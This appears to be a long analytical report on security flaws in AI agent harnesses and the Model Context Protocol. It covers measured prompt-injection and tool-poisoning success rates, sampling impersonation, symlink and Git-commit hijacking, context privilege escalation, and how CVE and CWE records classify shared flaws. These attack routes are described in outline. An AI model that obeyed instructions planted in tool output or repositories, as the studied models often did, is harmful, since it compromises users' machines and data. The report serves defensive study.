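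Anthropic also no longer formally owned MCP when OX wrote to the company. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OX's announcement still describes Anthropic as the maintainer.

### What the specification leaves open

MCP's documentation acknowledges, in a sentence quoted by the NSA, that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." This limit applies to more than local servers. The statement is true in that a specification cannot control what an application shows its user. But a specification can require the application to show something, and anyone can then point to a product that doesn't comply.

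The NSA blames both the protocol and the people who implement it. Among other concerns, it finds that MCP was released with a "flexible and underspecified design" that does not tie a session to an identity or require access tokens to expire. It also describes developers who deploy servers without understanding the consequences. In its example, someone sets up an unrestricted server for weather reports and later reuses it for sensitive data. A better specification might have prompted that developer to add access controls, but the developer would still have had to choose to add them.

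*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) goes further and argues that MCP's design makes attacks on agents more successful. It identifies three flaws in the specification.

MCP servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody verifies the declaration. A server that declares it only provides data can later try to do more, because the specification does not require the client to check each message against the original declaration.

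The second concerns sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the client's model to complete a prompt. The server can label its text as coming from the user. Maloyan and Namiot looked at Claude Desktop, Cursor and the coding assistant Continue, and none showed users that such a message came from a server.

The third is the lack of a boundary between servers, which the WhatsApp demonstration exploited. Maloyan and Namiot accept that combining tools is the purpose of MCP, but want the user to consent before data crosses from one server to another.

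To measure the effect, they ran 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 710 from two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 for MCP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B used tools for files, Git repositories, databases and Slack, as well as a deliberately malicious server. For comparison, they also ran the same tools as direct function calls without MCP, with the same malicious text and matching delays.

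| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data a server provides | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Attacks succeeded twice as often overall with MCP as without it. The increases ranged from 16.6 to 41 percentage points, though the paper's abstract omits the smallest and gives the range as 23–41%. In a separate test with one compromised server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server and 78.3% when there were five.

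The sampling result is the easiest to accept, because direct function calls have no equivalent feature. The increase in attacks that spread between servers is harder to explain. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it to MCP's lack of isolation, but tools connected by direct function calls also return their results into a single context. The set-ups may have differed in some other way, and the paper gives no margins of error. The models date from 2024, so current ones may respond differently.

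It is also unclear which version of the specification the paper analysed. The paper gives it as "v1.0, December 2024", but MCP names its versions by date and has no version 1.0. Anthropic calls the July 2026 release the fifth, and the three before it date from March, June and November 2025. Only the original release, from November 2024, is older, so the paper presumably describes that one. Three newer versions existed by the time the paper appeared.

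### AttestMCP and its price

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP. Each server would have a signed certificate stating what it may do, and each message would include a code that authenticates its sender. Clients would reject repeated or expired messages, label each sampling request with the server that sent it, and ask the user before data moved between servers.

The delay is small, at a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client has stored the result of the certificate check. Managing the certificates would take more effort, because companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains would each have to operate a certificate authority, recognise one another's certificates and revoke a compromised one within four hours in an emergency. Until most servers took part, users would probably choose the permissive mode that accepts unsigned servers, which according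 to the paper would cancel the benefit.

Stricter isolation also makes agents less useful. They completed 94.2% of tasks with no isolation, 87.4% when users had to approve each flow of data between servers, and 61.8% when the client blocked all such flows.

The paper's results for AttestMCP are inconsistent. Maloyan and Namiot say that it asks for user approval by default, and in their test of isolation levels, 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded under that setting. But they report a rate of 8.7% for AttestMCP, exactly the rate under strict isolation. If the lower rate depends on strict isolation, about a third of the tasks fail as a result. The approval setting causes far fewer failures but also appears to protect much less. Even the 31.7% rate depends on users reading every request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may get into the habit of clicking "Allow".

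Some of the protection doesn't need a new protocol. Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP as an addition to the client. A host can identify which server sent a message by the connection it arrived on, and they concede that the host could use this to warn users. That weakens their claim that better implementations alone cannot mitigate these flaws. They can still make the more modest but useful argument that a mandatory rule would protect people whose host doesn't provide such protection voluntarily.

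### What later versions changed

The maintainers have revised the specification four times since the original release, and much of the security work has gone into remote servers.

The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol added annotations that let a server describe a tool as read-only or destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2025). These help a client decide when to ask for approval, but the server writes them, so a dishonest server can mislabel its tools. The June version requires clients to specify which server an access token is for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens, and it added a page of security guidance. The November version let servers request further permissions step by step. It also let models call tools during sampling. Maloyan and Namiot criticised sampling two months later.

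The July 2026 version then deprecated sampling. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but the maintainers say new implementations shouldn't adopt it. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends that servers call a model provider directly instead. Those requests would not pass through the user's client, so a server could not use them to pose as the user there. Existing clients remain exposed until they drop the feature or show where each request comes from.

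The same release abolished sessions, which also made part of the NSA's May criticism outdated. Attackers can no longer hijack a protocol session, although they could still misuse a stolen handle. Model Context Protocol (2026) also describes authorization rules that follow the OAuth and OpenID Connect standards more closely.

The other two flaws in *Breaking the Protocol* look less settled. The project's Security Interest Group lists server identity among its topics. Related groups are working on trust and sensitivity labels, and on interceptors, components that could enforce security decisions while an agent runs. STDIO remains a transport, so clients still have to start local servers.

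### Do other protocols have the same gaps?

There is much less evidence about MCP's alternatives. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents pass tasks to one another, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools. A2A works over a network, so the dispute about starting local servers has no direct counterpart there, but A2A systems can also lack authentication. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites a count by TrendAI Research, which had found 285 A2A systems on the internet by December 2025, none with authentication.

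That count cannot show whether the protocol or the operators were at fault, and it covers only systems that outsiders could find. But it suggests that switching from MCP to another protocol would not by itself make operators check who is calling. Connecting tools without a protocol would not solve prompt injection either. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, more than a quarter of attacks succeeded against tools connected by direct function calls.

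### Who can remove which flaw?

Implementers can themselves close the holes OX demonstrated. A product can limit users to a fixed set of servers with fixed arguments and enforce that limit on its backend. It can also require a login and prevent the agent from editing its own server list unless the user has seen the change. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT released patches without any change to the development kits.

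Only the maintainers can change the kits' defaults. Their security policy already provides for coordinated fixes when several official kits share a vulnerability, so they could add a warning flag in all ten languages at once. Instead, they have left each team to discover the danger for itself.

Certificates that every client recognises and mandatory labels showing where a message came from both need a common standard. A single vendor can build either for its own products but can't make other companies' servers cooperate. A host can keep servers separate without a common standard, because it controls all the connections and can ask the user before passing data from one server to another. The specification's maintainers could still make this separation compulsory.

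Neither group can stop the model from following instructions in data it was only supposed to read. AttestMCP still let 12.4% of attacks through. Most of these arrived in content that a server had legitimately retrieved, a problem that Maloyan and Namiot say no change to the protocol can solve.

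## When do similar flaws count as one systemic class?

No standards body appears to have published an agreed test for when similar flaws count as one systemic class. The CVE programme has rules for how many CVE numbers to assign to a shared flaw, and the CWE catalogue sorts flaws by type, but neither determines whether flaws in different vendors' products have the same underlying cause. Two programs can contain the same type of flaw for unrelated reasons. For example, command injection (CWE-78) has affected both home routers and MCP servers, but a router maker learns little from a patch to an MCP server.

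The NSA comes closest to a definition, but it uses "class" in at least three ways in its May 2026 guidance. It calls arbitrary code execution a class, which groups flaws by effect and covers four CWE types. It also calls naming collisions a class, which groups flaws by mechanism. In a naming collision, a client may load the wrong tool because two tools from different sources have similar names. Finally, the NSA describes tool poisoning and related attacks as a class of threats that is "systemic rather than isolated", because they can subvert many agent pipelines.

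Grouping flaws by effect helps developers least. GhostApproval and Plugin4Shell can both let an attacker run code on a programmer's machine, but preventing the first requires checking file paths and the second, Git commits.

The number of database entries doesn't establish whether flaws belong to one class either. The OECD's incident monitor covers all six GhostApproval products in a single entry, *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Its summary is AI-generated, and the page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry reflects one announcement, and the OECD has not ruled on the cause.

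### Five tests

The way researchers and vendors argued over the 2026 disclosures implies five tests. The NSA states parts of two, and the rest are inferences.

| Test | Question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One root cause | Is the same check missing in every product? | Inferred from the arguments of Wiz, AIR and OX Security |
| Independent vendors | Do separate companies or projects make the products? | The NSA states that a systemic threat reaches many pipelines; the need for independence is inferred |
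| A reason for the spread | Can anyone explain how the flaw got into each product? | Inferred from OX's argument about the MCP kits |
| Comparable conditions | Does an attacker need similar access each time? | Inferred from the dispute between AIR and GitHub over hosting |
| Continued exposure | Do the other products stay vulnerable after one vendor's fix? | The NSA states a stronger version |

In the stronger version, the NSA says the risks of MCP systems are not "isolated problems that can be patched at the interface or endpoint level", meaning that local patches are not enough even for the product that receives them. GhostApproval would not meet that standard, since AWS, Cursor and Google each repaired their own product. It still meets the weaker one, because none of those repairs helped Windsurf's users.

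If other products stay vulnerable after one vendor fixes its flaw, that alone is weak evidence that the flaws belong to one systemic class. Any two unrelated bugs would meet the same test, because fixing one doesn't fix the other. The test is informative only after researchers have shown that the flaws share a cause.

Comparable conditions matter more for ranking flaws by severity than for grouping them. SQL injection is the same flaw on a public search page and behind an administrator's login, although the public page is in far more danger. A difference in who can reach the flaw shouldn't exclude a product from the class, but it means the class can't have a single severity rating.

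Whether similar flaws count as one class therefore depends mostly on their root cause and why they spread. Wiz's main reason for calling GhostApproval "not a collection of individual bugs" is that one technique worked on six assistants. That suggests a shared flaw, but a technique can succeed in different products for different reasons. The better evidence is that all six assistants wrote through a symbolic link without first checking where it led.

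### Why the same flaw turns up in several products

The simplest reason to treat similar flaws as one systemic class is that they come from shared code. Security researchers call it a software monoculture when many systems depend on the same component, as many products do on MCP's official development kits. A flaw in a kit may affect every product built on it, but one repair to the kit can also reach every product that upgrades.

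Separate teams can also make the same design assumption in code they wrote themselves. The makers of the assistants in GhostApproval assumed that a path inside the project folder leads to a file in that folder. The four vendors in Plugin4Shell assumed that Git would return the commit they asked for. All four shared Git as a component, but Git was behaving normally. AIR's researchers told Help Net Security that Git allows a branch name that looks like a commit identifier by default. The vendors' mistake was not checking the result, and each has to correct it in its own agent.

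Using coding agents from two vendors gives a company little protection against flaws that come from an assumption both vendors share. The same kind of malicious repository worked against both Cursor and Antigravity, which come from different companies. Using two vendors is still a sensible way to keep a bug in one product from affecting all the company's developers at once.

Finally, a flaw can spread across vendors because of a property of language models themselves. Indirect prompt injection and tool poisoning, for example, work because a model may follow instructions in untrusted text. It may still do so after the agent's maker rewrites the harness or drops MCP.

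One attack can depend on more than one of these. In GhostApproval, the model followed instructions from a malicious repository, and then the harness wrote to the wrong file. Blocking either step would have stopped the attack. The vendors that released fixes changed the harness, because they knew how to do that.

### The five disclosures compared

| Case | One root cause | Independent vendors | Reason for the spread | Comparable conditions | Continued exposure | Verdict |
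|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDIO flaw | Yes, where outsiders could choose the start command | Yes | Shared code or a common assumption | No | Yes | A class, but smaller than OX's list |
| GhostApproval | Yes for links, no for approval dialogs | Yes | Common assumption | Mostly | Yes | A class, with a second one inside it |
| Plugin4Shell | Yes | Yes | Common assumption about Git | Depends on the Git host | Yes | A class |
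| CoreBreak | Only if worded broadly | Yes | Common assumption | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Novee's findings | No | Yes | None known | No | Yes, but only because the bugs are unrelated | Not a class |

The dispute between OX and Anthropic affects how the STDIO flaw is explained more than whether it counts as one systemic class. If OX is right, the flaw spread through the kits. If Anthropic is right, the kits are not at fault, but the developers of LangFlow, Letta and Flowise still made the same mistake of treating text in a server-settings field as if it came from someone entitled to run programs on the machine. One way to decide between the explanations is to examine products that start local servers with their own code. If they also have the flaw, the kits are not its main cause.

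Some of OX's cases fit less well. In Windsurf, an outsider chose the command, but through the agent, so a stricter web form would not have prevented the attack. The marketplaces that accepted OX's malicious test server don't belong in the class, because they failed at vetting software.

Wiz describes GhostApproval's two flaws as layers of a single flaw. All six assistants followed symbolic links without checking them (CWE-61), but only the three that asked before writing showed a dialog that named the wrong file (CWE-451). The two flaws need different fixes, because showing the real path in the dialog doesn't protect a user whose agent has already written the file.

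Separating them therefore makes more sense. The link-following class may include more products than Wiz lists. Rowe's *SymJack* names six products in which the security company Adversa AI found symlink hijacking, and four of them were not among Wiz's six: Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI, Grok Build CLI and Codex CLI. If Rowe's second-hand list is accurate, the weakness has affected at least ten coding agents.

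The class of misleading dialogs includes only three of the six products in Wiz's disclosure, but it also includes Claude Desktop and Cline, whose dialogs could hide part of a long parameter with no symbolic link involved. A single disclosure can therefore contain two classes, and one of them can include products that the disclosure never mentions.

Plugin4Shell is the clearest case of one systemic class. Gemini CLI's mechanism differed from the one in the other three agents, but the same final check stops both versions. Defining the cause by the exact Git command would split the class in two without helping developers. The conditions vary more, because they depend on the Git host and on whether the agent updates plugins in the background. These differences change how urgently each group of users needs the fix.

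CoreBreak is the hardest to classify. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and the resumable mode of Google's ADK both ran tool calls that arrived in a user's message. Those two flaws are as alike as any pair in GhostApproval. Google's other flaw let someone forge an approval, and is closer to the flaw outside CoreBreak that Vercel fixed in June. The flaws in Vercel's sandbox packages came from identifying a program by a file path in its command line, a mistake that could occur in software without any AI.

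In all of these cases, the software never confirmed that the model had made the call or that a person had approved it. The fixes from Google and Vercel partly support grouping the flaws this way, because both check against the original tool call. A harness that ran only the calls it could verify its model had made, and tied approvals to those calls, would have avoided most of CoreBreak. The flaws therefore plausibly form one class, but the attacker needed a different kind of access in each case, so belonging to the same class doesn't make them equally dangerous.

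Novee's findings involve the same layer of the software but have little else in common. The available account comes from press coverage, which doesn't point to a common cause, though the technical details might still reveal one.

### What audits of many products add

An audit applies the same test to a fixed set of products and reports which passed as well as which failed, whereas a disclosure usually lists only the failures. Readers of an audit can therefore see what share of the tested products failed, and a product that passed may show how to fix the others. In Adversa AI's survey of 11 open-source agents, ten had command filters that researchers could bypass because the filters did not interpret commands as the shell did, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

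A shared symptom can be easier to find than a shared cause. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested three harnesses, OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot, with 128 cases. In each case, the agent had an ordinary task to do but came across an attacker's instruction on the way, perhaps in a set-up guide, a plugin's metadata or an email. The cases covered six phases of a harness's work:

- configuring the harness
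- adding extensions
- running tasks
- storing memory
- taking consequential actions
- recovering from an incident

Four models ran on all three harnesses, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only on OpenClaw. This gave 14 model-harness combinations, each tested three times on every case. Attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs. Averaged across the four models that ran on all three harnesses, configuration had the highest success rate on each harness.

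Configuration may have come out worst in all three harnesses simply because the 22 configuration cases, which were the same for each, were easier for an attacker than the rest. Such cases would produce that result on almost any harness, even without a shared weak spot. The harnesses may not be fully independent either, since HKUDS describes its assistant on the *nanobot* page as "inspired by OpenClaw". Bai and colleagues do not claim a shared cause. Reviewers can use their result to decide where to look, but would still have to find out which check is missing there.

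In the benchmark, how often attacks succeeded depended on both the harness and the model. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs on OpenClaw, 23.8% on Hermes and 12.6% on Nanobot, which suggests that obeying hidden instructions is not purely a property of the model. On OpenClaw alone, the rate varied from 31.2% with MiniMax M3 to 80.9% with Kimi K2.6.

Bai and colleagues suspect that harnesses differ in how they present a text's source and the user's authorization to the model, but acknowledge that comparing individual runs cannot establish causality. GPT-5.4 graded the runs, and on a sample of 360, its grades for attack success matched fixed checks 89.7% of the time. Grading errors could therefore explain small gaps between harnesses, but are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

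Recognising an attack was not enough to stop it. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw identified a concrete risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%, so in at least 29% of runs the model identified a risk and the attack still succeeded. Claude Code's model also noticed the misleading link in GhostApproval.

### CORA and the 282 context sources

In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the harness. Their tool, CORA, uses a language model to read a harness's source code and list everything the harness loads into the context, such as memory files, skills, settings and folder names. It then runs the harness to check the list. They applied CORA to 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw.

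Harnesses label each piece of context with a role, which indicates how much authority the text has. OpenAI's five roles, from most to least authority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Each source also has a scope, so its text may apply to one session, to one project or everywhere the user works.

The paper represents a source as a triple (s, ρ, σ), where s is the content, ρ the role and σ the scope. A context privilege escalation occurs when content from an attacker's source *j* reappears in another source *k*, and ρ<sub>j</sub> < ρ<sub>k</sub> or σ<sub>j</sub> < σ<sub>k</sub>, meaning the text has gained authority or reach. For example, an agent might save text from a web page in its memory file. The harness later loads that text with the authority of the memory file, although a stranger wrote it.

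The introduction reports 282 context sources "vulnerable" to such attacks, but in the evaluation that number counts sources whose text was confirmed to reach the model with a particular role and scope. CORA identified 463 sources and confirmed 282 of them by planting random markers. Agents are meant to load memory files, so this alone does not make a source vulnerable.

The tests of complete paths are better evidence. CORA found 1,761 pairs of sources in which text copied from one to the other could gain role, scope or both. It planted a harmless instruction in the less privileged source and checked whether the agent copied it to the more privileged one. Then it deleted the original, restarted the harness with an unrelated request and checked whether the agent acted on the copy. With GPT-5.5, the agent copied the instruction in 1,315 cases and acted on it in 1,034, just under 59% of all pairs.

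Every harness had working paths, ranging from 39% of candidates in Aider to 78% in Cline, with the same model throughout. However, the 1,034 paths are not all separate flaws, since one repair could close many of them. The number of pairs also rises quickly with the number of sources, so OpenClaw had 468 candidate paths from 41 sources and Claude Code had 51 from 15.

Codex and Claude Code give project instruction files the user role, while Cline, OpenClaw and four others give them the system role, which suggests that the teams did not simply copy one design. Yet text could gain authority or reach in all 12 harnesses. This points to a shared assumption that a file deserves as much trust as the folder it is in, combined with the models' tendency to obey what they read.

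OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline reduce the risk. Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a manifest listing every context source with its role and scope, similar to a software bill of materials. A manifest would make these flaws easier to find but would not stop an agent from saving untrusted instructions.

### Can a broad enough description turn anything into a class?

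A sceptic could accept this evidence and still object that the result depends on how broadly the root cause is worded, since a broad enough cause will fit any set of flaws. GhostApproval shows how easily this happens.

| Description of the cause | What it covers | The fix it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The harness writes through a symbolic link without checking where it leads | The link-following flaw in GhostApproval | Resolve the path and warn the user if it leaves the project |
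| The software acts on a name without checking what it refers to | GhostApproval, Plugin4Shell and the NSA's naming collisions | Look up the real target and compare it with the approved one |
| The software trusts something it has not verified | All of these, CoreBreak, the STDIO flaw and much of the history of computer security | Verify things |

The last description is true but useless to a developer. trackr.live's summary of CoreBreak as "one missing check" is almost as useless unless someone identifies the check.

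A useful class of flaws lets people predict where the next instance will be and points to one kind of fix. SQL injection meets this standard. It occurs when an application builds a database command by joining its own text to text from outside. Reviewers can search for this pattern in any company's code, in any programming language. The fix is parameterised queries, which keep the outside values separate from the command.

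Injection in general is a broader category that also includes shell commands and web pages. Reviewers still know roughly where to look, which is wherever outside text reaches an interpreter, but the fix depends on the interpreter. Because broader categories give less specific guidance, a reasonable rule is to choose the broadest description for which the fix stays the same. By that rule, GhostApproval and Plugin4Shell remain separate classes, because the first is fixed by resolving a file path and the second by reading back a Git commit.

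Both also help predict where else the same flaw might appear. Wiz found the flaw in one assistant, reasoned that others might have it, and confirmed it in all six it tested. For Plugin4Shell, the obvious places to look next are other programs that install pinned code from Git and never check which commit they got. Novee's findings offer no comparable guidance on where to look.

A correct prediction counts as evidence for a class only if it specifies the operation and the missing check before anyone runs the test. Coding agents are young and change quickly, so a vague prediction such as "a security flaw in the harness" will probably be right even if there is no class. Novee found flaws in all three vendors' agents without finding a class.

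Prompt injection is a harder case for this reply. It is easy to predict, because any agent that reads strangers' text may be vulnerable, but nobody has found an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. A strict reading would exclude the most widespread problem in the field only because no one can fix it. It seems better to ask whether a fix that worked in one product would be the right kind of fix for the others. Prompt injection passes this test, because a model that reliably separated instructions from data would help every agent that used it.

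Context privilege escalation fits less well as a single class because Li and colleagues discuss remedies as different as using fewer sources, filtering out malicious instructions and publishing manifests. Their broad category works better as a guide for auditors, with narrower classes inside it. For example, they found that sandboxes often leave an agent's memory folders unprotected, so an instruction from one project can affect all the others. To fix this specific flaw, a harness should not let a sandboxed agent change memory outside the current project unless the user approves it.

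## How do CVE, CWE and CVSS record a flaw that many products share?

When Wiz disclosed GhostApproval in July 2026, two of the six affected coding assistants had CVE numbers. Neither record mentions any other vendor's product, so a reader of one would not learn that five more assistants had the same kind of flaw. This is mostly because each CVE number is supposed to identify something that can be fixed on its own.

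### Who assigns the numbers

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers. Many are software makers that cover their own products, while others are research firms, open-source foundations or national response teams. Amazon assigned the number for the flaw in Amazon Q Developer, and GitHub assigned the number for the flaw in Cursor.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's maker, the right of first refusal to assign a CVE number. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, it has another CNA assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

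The CVE rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses "in a Product". An attack technique such as tool poisoning therefore doesn't get a CVE number, although a client that handles tool descriptions carelessly might. Deliberately malicious code doesn't count as a vulnerability either, which excludes the test server that OX Security submitted to MCP marketplaces. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method normally doesn't count, and this probably applies to most prompt-injection filters. But a CNA can't reject a report merely because the product uses AI.

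### One number or several?

The CVE programme normally gives two vulnerabilities separate numbers if they are "independently fixable", meaning a developer can fix one without fixing the other. In *CVE Counting* (2016), the programme proposed using this test instead of vulnerability type to decide how many numbers to assign.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) shows how the test works. The first number is for a flaw in versions of the language server before 1.65.0 that let commands in a project's configuration files run once the user trusted the workspace. The second is for the symbolic-link flaw, which affected versions before 1.69.0. A malicious workspace could exploit either flaw, but fixing the first left the second in place.

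When the same flaw affects several products, the count depends on how they came to share it.

| How the products share the flaw | What the CNA does | If the CNA is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| They contain the same vulnerable code | "MUST NOT assign more than one CVE ID" | Should assign different numbers |
| They have separate code | Should assign different numbers | Should assign different numbers |
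| They use a function or specification that has a secure way of being used | Must number each known vulnerable implementation | Should number each implementation |
| They use a function or specification that has no secure way of being used | Must assign a single number | Should number each implementation |

AWS's symbolic-link flaw is a case of shared code. The affected language server is part of Amazon Q plugins for four development environments, and one CVE number covers all four. AWS also told anyone maintaining a modified copy of the code to add the fix.

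Antigravity and Windsurf, two of the other GhostApproval products, may also share code. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google based Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, and Antigravity still had flaws that the blog's author had reported to Windsurf in May 2025. If the licensed code also contained the symbolic-link flaw, the two products should share one CVE number, and they would not be independent examples of the same mistake. Nobody has shown that it did, so the rules favour separate numbers.

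The dispute over MCP's STDIO transport falls under the rule for functions and specifications. A developer can use the official kits safely by writing a fixed start command into the code. Each product that lets outsiders choose the command therefore needs its own CVE number, and OX's list gives one to LiteLLM, for example. If the kits had a flaw, the products that inherited it would share one number.

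The rule is harder to apply to tool poisoning. If a client can use MCP safely by isolating servers and showing users when a description changes, each client that doesn't do this gets its own CVE number. Maloyan and Namiot argue that better implementations can't fix the protocol's flaws, which would suggest a single number for MCP itself. In *The CVE program's new rules*, Semgrep quotes the same wording for shared code and complains of "much ambiguity" about dependencies, protocols and frameworks. A CNA that can't tell why several products have a flaw should split it into several records, so uncertainty about the cause makes a class of flaws harder to recognize.

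### When the vendor says there is no vulnerability

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report in February, while it was still private. At that stage, a researcher who wants a CVE number has to open a dispute. An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* gave the CNA three business days to acknowledge the objection and five to rule on it, so the organisation whose judgment was in question made the first decision. VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates the current version to July 2025.

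The 72-hour rule applied once Wiz published on 8 July, and a refusal to assign a CVE number could have been escalated to a Root. Wiz doesn't mention requesting a CVE number for Claude Code, and its table lists none.

The CVE rules favour creating a record. If a supplier accepts that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but there is no matching rule that they should accept a supplier's denial. A CNA that can't decide clearly after a reasonable effort should assign a CVE ID so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

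Anthropic's argument about its threat model matters in the CVE system. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, for example, asks in its CNA checklist whether a flaw violates the security model the software is meant to enforce. But the CVE definition also covers violations of an "implicit security policy". A dialog that asks permission to edit one file implies the agent will edit that file, so Wiz would have had a reasonable case.

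Once a record exists, a CNA can mark it as disputed and must explain why. Databases in the programme have to display the explanation. Claude Code's record could have set out both companies' positions in this way, but a report that the vendor rejects at the outset may never produce a record to mark. (In the CVE catalogue, "rejected" means something else, namely a number that a CNA has withdrawn, perhaps because it was a duplicate.)

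CNAs should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, which applies to Augment and Windsurf. They should also assign numbers to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, and mark those records "unsupported-when-assigned". Google could therefore have recorded the Plugin4Shell flaw in Gemini CLI even though it wouldn't patch the flaw. Digital Matters found no CVE number for Plugin4Shell in any of the four products, so the clearest systemic class of 2026 may be missing from the CVE catalogue.

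### Flaws in hosted services

A CNA can't refuse a CVE number merely because the product is a cloud service. If every affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record must have the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". AWS assigned CVE-2026-18830 to a flaw in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore even though it had already fixed the service and customers had nothing to install.

Not every provider will do the same. The rules recommend disclosure and a CVE number when a flaw could cause significant harm or when others need to act or assess their risk. A provider that has already fixed its own service may decide that neither condition applies. AgentCore's CVE number doesn't cover Strands, which can run on a customer's own machines and had none when The Hacker News reported on it.

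### Searching for GhostApproval

The official entries for GhostApproval are the CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) and, for AWS, *CVE-2026-12958 Detail* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

| | Cursor | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2026-50549 | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Weakness type | CWE-59 | CWE-61 |
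| CVSS 4.0 score | 9.3 (critical) | 8.5 (high) |
| Where the attack comes from | Network | Local |
| User interaction | None | Passive |
| Description mentions AI | Yes | No |

A search for "GhostApproval" finds neither description, and a search for "Amazon Q" misses the AWS one, which names only "Language Servers for AWS". Both descriptions contain the word "symlink", but so do descriptions of much other software.

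Searching by weakness type doesn't work well either. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the AWS flaw's type as "Unavailable / Other" in *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) but files Cursor's flaw under CWE-59 in *CVE-2026-50549* (2026). Even in databases that record a type for both flaws, a search for one type misses the flaw filed under the other. It also returns unrelated products, such as the web template engine Smarty in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*.

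A search for Claude Code and symbolic links can turn up a different flaw from the one Wiz raised. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a sandbox escape, in which a sandboxed process creates a symbolic link and Claude Code's unsandboxed process follows it out of the workspace. Wiz complained that the approval dialog hid the real destination.

Even Cursor's own CVE record doesn't quite match Wiz's account. Wiz describes a user who clicks Accept in a dialog that shows the wrong path. According to the CVE record, Cursor checks where the path leads, but if the check fails, it falls back to the original path and writes without approval. The record doesn't mention misleading dialogs, the second class of flaws in Wiz's disclosure, so someone relying on it would learn only about the faulty path check. The CVE number may cover both problems or only the one described in the record.

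CVE records about MCP are similarly hard to search for. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found 119 records by searching for the protocol's name and abbreviation, but kept only 24. The abbreviation is also used in chip packaging, industrial control and the Linux kernel. The search wouldn't have found the two GhostApproval records, because neither description mentions MCP.

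AWS's flaw has several identifiers. Vulners' *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists a European number and one from the company Positive Technologies, while OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) adds a GitHub number. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12958 (GCVE-0-2026-12958)* (2026) gives another version of the CVE number. All these identifiers refer to the same flaw in AWS's software, and none connects it to Cursor.

### What CWE can express

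CWE arranges weaknesses at four main levels, from pillars (the broadest) through classes and bases to variants. A "class" in CWE is a broad type of mistake and doesn't imply that several vendors share it. Bases are usually the most useful level for developers because they are specific enough to suggest a fix but don't depend on one programming language or product.

| Entry | Level | The mistake |
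|---|---|---|
| CWE-77, command injection | Class | Building a command from outside text without neutralising it |
| CWE-78, OS command injection | Base | Doing this with an operating system command |
| CWE-94, code injection | Base | Building program code from outside text |
| CWE-95, eval injection | Variant | Passing outside text to a function that runs text as code |
| CWE-59, link following | Base | Opening a file without preventing a link from leading elsewhere |
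| CWE-61, Unix symbolic-link following | Composite | A combination of weaknesses that lets an attacker misuse such a link on Unix |
| CWE-1427, improper neutralisation of input for LLM prompting | Base | Building a prompt in a way that leaves the model unable to separate outside text from the developer's instructions |

The NSA associates the first four entries with arbitrary code execution in MCP systems. The correct entry depends on what the software did with the outside text. A tool that pastes a file name into a shell command belongs under CWE-78. For a tool that passes a formula to Python's `eval` function, CWE-95 fits better.

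MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains CWE, added CWE-1427 for prompt injection in 2024. The entry identifies the way a product builds its prompt as a cause, but knowing this doesn't lead to a fix as reliable as the one for OS command injection.

CWE-1426, also from 2024, covers failing to validate a generative model's output. The maker of a harness can add this missing check. CWE-1434, added in 2025, covers inference settings, such as temperature, that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. It also describes a cause, but has little to do with the flaws in this field.

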